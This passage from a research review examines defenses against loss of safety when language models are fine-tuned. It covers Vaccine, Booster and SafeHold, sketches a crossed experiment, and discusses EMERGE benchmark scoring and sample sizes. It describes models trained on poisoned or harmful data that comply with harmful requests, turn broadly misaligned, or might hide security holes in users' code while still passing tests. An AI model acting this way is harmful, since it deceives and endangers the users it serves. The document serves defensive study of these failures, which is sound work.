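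Researchers could extend SafeTuneBed to meet all four criteria without rebuilding it. They would add a dataset such as insecure code, a test with open-ended questions, and a judge to rate the answers. The package accepts new datasets and tests as small additions. Researchers would also have to give each defense the same settings on every dataset, because SafeTuneBed stores separate settings for each combination of defense and dataset. Separate settings make published experiments easier to repeat, but they let a defense run at a different strength on each dataset.

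### One safety score can hide another

Even among replies to harmful requests, two reasonable measures can rank defenses differently. Suppose one model refuses five of ten requests and gives dangerous answers to the other five. A second model refuses none, but its answers are so vague that they do little harm. The first model has the higher refusal rate, but the second may do better on a score for harmful content.

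Akram and colleagues report a possible case of this in their work with Vaccine and Booster, two defenses that a provider applies during safety training, before it sees any customer data. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations in the direction that most increases the loss on the safety data, then trains the model to give safe answers despite the disturbance. If g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the activations, the disturbance is ρ · g/‖g‖, so ρ sets its size.

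Booster works on the weights instead. It computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful examples, takes a small trial step that would make the model more harmful, and computes the gradient again as g̃_h. It then undoes the step and trains with

g_final = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the ordinary gradient from the safety data. If we treat the direction of the trial step as fixed, the difference in brackets is the gradient of how much that step would lower the harmful loss. Training against it therefore makes a later harmful step less effective.

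Akram and colleagues applied the two methods together to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the model on poisoned data. The combined defense had the lowest score for harmful content on OpenAI's moderation classifier (0.315), but Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate (50%). Akram and colleagues point out that researchers usually summarize a defense with a single number, which can hide that it strengthens one part of safety and leaves another unprotected.

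The example is much weaker than the argument. Akram and colleagues used ten prompts and one training run for each defense, so a refusal rate of 50% means five refusals. The 95% confidence interval for five out of ten is about 24% to 76%. Increasing ρ reduced flagged content fairly clearly, but increasing λ had a weaker and less regular effect on refusals. Akram and colleagues call the trade-off an observed pattern, not a statistically established effect.

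Both of their measures concern responses to harmful requests, so even together they don't satisfy the fourth criterion. But defenses like these would suit a fuller test because the provider fixes their settings in advance, which would keep them the same across fine-tuning runs. Researchers could prepare one protected model, then fine-tune separate copies on mathematics, poisoned data and insecure code.

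### A defense tested only on harmful data

Tian and colleagues report results only for training sets that are entirely harmful, although their setup also allows for entirely harmless ones. They define a mixed dataset in which a fraction f of the examples is harmful, and call f = 0% the "benign-only boundary". They also write that their defense, SafeHold, supports datasets with varying shares of harmful data.

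SafeHold combines anchoring with replay. The provider chooses eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal for all of them. At every training step, a KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply close to the original model's. A second term trains the model to write the whole refusal. The total loss is

L = L_user + 0.6 · L_anchor + 1.0 · L_refusal

They fine-tuned five models for two passes over 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested the models on three sets of requests for harmful code, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge. The table shows averages over the five models. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest requests that a model refused outright, excluding unusable replies.

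| Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% | 4.3% |
| No defense | 95.1% | 59.0% |
| First-token penalty only | 71.9% | Not averaged |
| Written refusals only | 43.3% | Not averaged |
| SafeHold | 23.1% | 2.7% |

Writing out the refusal protected the models more than matching their original probabilities did, and combining the two worked best. Written refusals had also made Mistral much safer in the earlier replay experiment, but over-refusal rose sharply. With SafeHold it fell slightly, so written refusals don't always make a model refuse more harmless requests.

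After training on compliant answers, undefended models complied with 95% of harmful requests yet refused 59% of harmless ones. This over-refusal rate is strange, and without an explanation for it, the low over-refusal with SafeHold is also hard to interpret.

Testing SafeHold on harmless data would be especially useful because its effect could be quite different there. Over 600 training steps, the model sees each harmful example twice, for 600 presentations in all, and sees the eight refused requests 4,800 times in total. The customer's harmful examples push the model toward compliance, which counteracts the refusal training. Mathematics problems don't directly push it toward compliance, so the same refusal training might make it refuse too much.

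The results were also sensitive to the weight of the refusal term. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the attack success rate was 34.8% at the standard weight of 1.0, but 69.7% at half that weight and 59.2% at twice it. The standard weight gave the lowest average attack success on all five models. It may therefore fit these tests unusually well, and there is little reason to assume it would also suit harmless data.

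Tian and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the activations of undefended models after harmful training, even though those models complied with almost all the harmful requests. This suggests that the models still had the information that a request was harmful but had learned to comply anyway. The result doesn't show that the original safety mechanism survived, because they trained a new classifier for each model.

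The study doesn't test for unprompted misbehaviour either. It measures ordinary programming with HumanEval, which checks whether a program produces the right results. A program with a hidden security hole can pass HumanEval, so a model that had learned to sabotage its users' code might still score well.

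## What experiment would show whether a defense fails because it targets the wrong cause?

The experiment would fine-tune copies of one model on data that cause each kind of erosion, with and without each defense, and give every copy the same tests. None of the fifteen studies above did this. The experiment would have four conditions: no defense, a KL penalty, replay, and preventative steering with a persona vector. Each would run on the five datasets in this table, for twenty combinations in total.

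| Kind of erosion | Training data | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | School mathematics problems | None, because the data are already harmless |
| Trained compliance | The same problems, with 10% replaced by harmful requests and harmful answers | The same problems, with 10% replaced by harmless requests and helpful answers |
| Acquired disposition | Bad answers to medical questions | Good answers to the same questions, of similar length |

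A matched control should resemble the harmful data in everything except the harm. For poisoned data, the closest match would pair the same harmful requests with refusals, but that amounts to replay and would protect the model. Harmless requests avoid this problem but match less closely.

The controls are needed because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model appear to have a bad disposition. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. They fine-tuned another copy on 200 correct answers that mention things like manure or stool samples. GPT-4o mini judged 5.9% of the first model's coherent answers misaligned, and 4.5% of the second's. Kaczér and colleagues got 4.0% from a different model fine-tuned on insecure code. Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know whether lost safety training,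 lost ability or a change of character produced their results.

The model also has to be vulnerable to both kinds of erosion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a reasonable candidate, since it lost refusals after training on Alpaca and became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, but a pilot run would have to show that training on mathematics weakens its refusals too. Some models barely change after harmful fine-tuning, so every defense tested on them would appear to work. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on thirteen harmful datasets raised its average misalignment rate only from 13.5% to 13.7%.

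### The interaction to look for

The simple scheme predicts an interaction, meaning that a defense helps more against one kind of erosion than against the other. All the numbers in the next table are invented, for a case where the original model scores 0% on both tests.

| Defense (invented results) | Harmful answers after mathematics | Misaligned answers after bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
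| KL penalty | 15% | 30% |
| Persona vector | 54% | 4% |
| A weak defense | 45% | 30% |

Here the KL penalty reduces harm by 45 points after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 10 after fine-tuning on bad advice. The vector reduces it by 6 points after mathematics and 36 after bad advice. Subtracting the vector's difference from the penalty's gives an interaction of (45 − 10) − (6 − 36) = 65 points.

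The weak defense and the KL penalty leave the same number of misaligned answers after bad advice, so that column alone can't show whether a defense has the wrong target or does little anywhere. The difference appears in the mathematics column, where the KL penalty works with its strength unchanged and the weak defense still does little.

Measuring the reduction in harm in points can mislead, though. The weak defense removes a quarter of the harm in both columns, but this is 15 points in one and 10 in the other, which looks like a small interaction. Researchers should choose between points and proportions before they see the results. A reversal of rank is safer evidence. In the table, the KL penalty does better than the vector after mathematics and worse after bad advice, and this remains true under any rescaling of either test that preserves the order of scores.

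Showing that a defense doesn't help at all is harder, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests for this kind of claim. For example, researchers might decide in advance that a benefit under 5 points is too small to matter, then declare a failure only if the whole confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero. The paper also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference.

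Mathematics and medicine differ in more than the kind of erosion they cause, so a single pair of datasets isn't enough. Harmless Python exercises and insecure code would make a good second pair, because both are about programming. If the ranks reverse there too, a difference in topic is less likely to explain the reversal.

Gupta and colleagues argue that measurements are enough to support a claim about what a model does, but that a claim about why it misbehaves requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. Saying that a defense fails because it targets the wrong cause is a claim about why, so it requires both. The crossed experiment intervenes on the data and the defense, but it wouldn't identify the mechanism inside the model.

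### Equal learning

Because the strongest KL penalties stopped misalignment by stopping learning, researchers should save copies of the undefended model throughout training and compare each defended model with the copy that has learned the task equally well. Suppose a defended model has learned 70% as much as usual and gives misaligned answers 2% of the time. If the undefended copy at 70% also gives them 2% of the time, the defense has only slowed learning. If that copy gives them 15% of the time, the defense has reduced misalignment by more than slower learning would explain.

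A fair comparison between datasets needs the same defense strength for all of them, but the strength that permits equal learning may differ between datasets. The best compromise is probably to run several strengths on every dataset, publish all the results, and base the main comparison on a strength that allows at least 90% of normal learning on every dataset. There may be no such strength, which would be useful to know because a company that sells fine-tuning can't always tell what kind of data a customer has uploaded, and so can't always choose a strength to suit it.

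Whether the model learns the task is also an odd measure when the task is giving bad medical advice. One solution is to write all the medical answers, good and bad, in an unfamiliar report format. Researchers could then check whether a defense stops the model from learning the harmless format along with the advice. They would have to ask the general questions both with and without that format, since misalignment can appear only when a prompt contains a cue from the training data.

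### Training after the defense ends

Broad misalignment can return when a KL penalty is removed, so every defended model should be trained further without its defense. This extra training should use harmless mathematics problems, because more bad advice can teach the disposition afresh. If a model that seemed well behaved starts giving malicious answers after a few hundred mathematics problems, it probably learned the disposition earlier. The models trained on good medical answers should get the same extra training, in case mathematics alone causes some of the change.

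The models first trained on mathematics need a different check. Researchers could continue training them on the same kind of problems without the defense and count the steps until refusals fade. If a model that never had a defense took a similar number of steps, that would mean the protection lasts only while the defense is on.

### Measuring more than one kind of harm

EMERGE, the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, would supply most of the tests. It has 3,202 items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive language, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Each behaviour has its own scoring instructions, and the result is a change from the original model:

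Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it covers half of the 40 points left before 100%.

EMERGE leaves out test items on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical answers doesn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of them. About 97% of the items remain for a model trained on one medical dataset, and 98% for a model trained on one mathematics dataset. A fair comparison would test every model only on the items that remain for both datasets.

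The items on weapons, dangerous content and abuse are mostly harmful requests, so they can detect lost refusals. The other items test for other faults, but many encourage the fault they test for, for example by pressing the model to deny a fact it can otherwise state correctly. The experiment should therefore also keep the usual open-ended questions, which don't encourage any particular fault.

EMERGE counts a refusal as a good answer for four of the behaviours and excludes refusals for the other four. It reports the refusal rate separately but has no test set designed for over-refusal, so the experiment would also need XSTest or OR-Bench.

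As Nadaf points out, a separate coherence score keeps garbled text from counting as misaligned. But discarding incoherent answers leaves a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set to judge. In the EMERGE experiments, Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. Reporting misaligned and incoherent answers side by side is better than discarding the incoherent ones.

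EMERGE tests general ability with science questions, school mathematics and instruction-following, and flags any model that loses more than five points. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and also showed the largest rise in misbehaviour, so lost ability may explain part of that rise. In the crossed experiment, the mathematics test couldn't measure general ability in models trained on mathematics.

### What one misalignment rate can hide

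EMERGE fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and compared the usual rate, measured with eight open-ended questions, with results for the eight separate behaviours. Among the fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had identical rates. In the typical pair, the behaviour that differed most differed by 0.28 on the Δ scale, compared with 0.07 when the test items were resampled for a single model. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest gap was usually in deception.

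A rate of zero on the eight questions can be just as uninformative. After training on insecure code, the models averaged 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination had risen by 0.18. A defense that reduced the rate to zero could leave a problem like this unfixed.

The usual single rate still has some use, since pairs with identical rates differed by only 0.041 in their average change across all eight behaviours. The behaviours also tend to rise and fall together, and the differences shrink when misalignment is severe. It seems reasonable to keep the single rate for the main comparison and use the eight behaviours to see what a defense misses.

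EMERGE's controls mostly behaved as hoped. Harmful data raised the average score by 0.233, while the controls lowered it by 0.023. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, whose score rose by 0.275 after training on secure code, a larger increase than many models showed after training on harmful data. This study did not use EMERGE to test defenses.

Testing three defenses on eight behaviours requires 24 comparisons with the undefended model on each dataset. If the tests were independent and no defense had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 71%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison. Researchers should also name their main outcomes before they begin.

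### Judges and thresholds

Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers to see how much the measurement alone could change the result. For a model that Kaczér and colleagues had trained on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.9% if only alignment scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.0% if a score of exactly 30 counted too. When Gupta and colleagues instead averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each one, the rate was 32.7% under either rule.

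The choice of judge had a similar effect. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini raised the rate for the model trained on unpopular tastes from 3.7% to 8.0%, and counting boundary scores as well raised it to 12.9%. That increase is larger than many of the differences between defenses in earlier sections, so a crossed experiment must use one scoring rule throughout.

The choice of threshold affects comparisons within a study less than it affects the rates themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compared misalignment before and after a further stage of training, using five thresholds from 20 to 40. At each threshold, over 96% of the 75 comparisons went in the same direction. In EMERGE, the ranking of the eight models stayed almost the same across fifteen combinations of thresholds.

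Even so, a judge may be stricter on one model's style of answer than on another's, which could create a false interaction. Using two judges from different companies gives some protection against this. EMERGE uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 mini, and both ranked the eight models identically. Their agreement with a human annotator was only moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.3 for the weapons questions. Human reviewers should check a sample of the answers, especially where the judges disagree.

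### How many prompts

Suppose one defense leaves 5% of answers misaligned and another leaves 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

independent prompts. EMERGE's 400 items per behaviour come close. An interaction of 5 points between rates of this size would need about 860 per arm, because it combines the errors of four rates instead of two. The simple scheme predicts much larger interactions, however, and fewer than 100 prompts per arm would usually reveal one of 30 points.

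Many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Asking each question many times doesn't make up for this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

variance = (V + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of questions, K is the number of answers to each, V is the variation between questions, and W is the variation between answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only W/K.

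Suppose a hypothetical model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time on each of six questions and never on the other 18, for an average of 10%. With 100 answers per question, treating all 2,400 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If the 24 questions are a sample of everything a user might ask, the correct standard error is about 3.6 points. The 2,400 answers then give about as much precision as single answers to 70 independent prompts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 17%.

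Using all 72 of the original misalignment questions helps, but asking each one only once still gives too imprecise an estimate. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) classifies a model as dangerous if its rate of misaligned answers exceeds 6%. Five misaligned answers out of 72 exceed that threshold, but they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

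The comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question, which removes much of the variation due to question difficulty. In his example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third, so 430 is somewhat high for a paired comparison. Prompts that share wording reduce precision, since they aren't really independent.

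### How many training runs

Testing a model on more prompts can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only two of the five affected models became misaligned in both of their runs. EMERGE used one run for each combination of model and dataset, so its narrow confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test items.

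The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs, which a pilot would have to measure. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two defenses takes about seven runs of each, even with unlimited prompts. Seven runs of all twenty combinations would mean 140 fine-tuned models, before counting different strengths or the second pair of datasets. EMERGE needed 208 models, including controls, and some had 70 billion weights. A university group should be able to afford an experiment on a single 7-billion-weight model, particularly if it tries each strength once and repeats only the ones it will compare.
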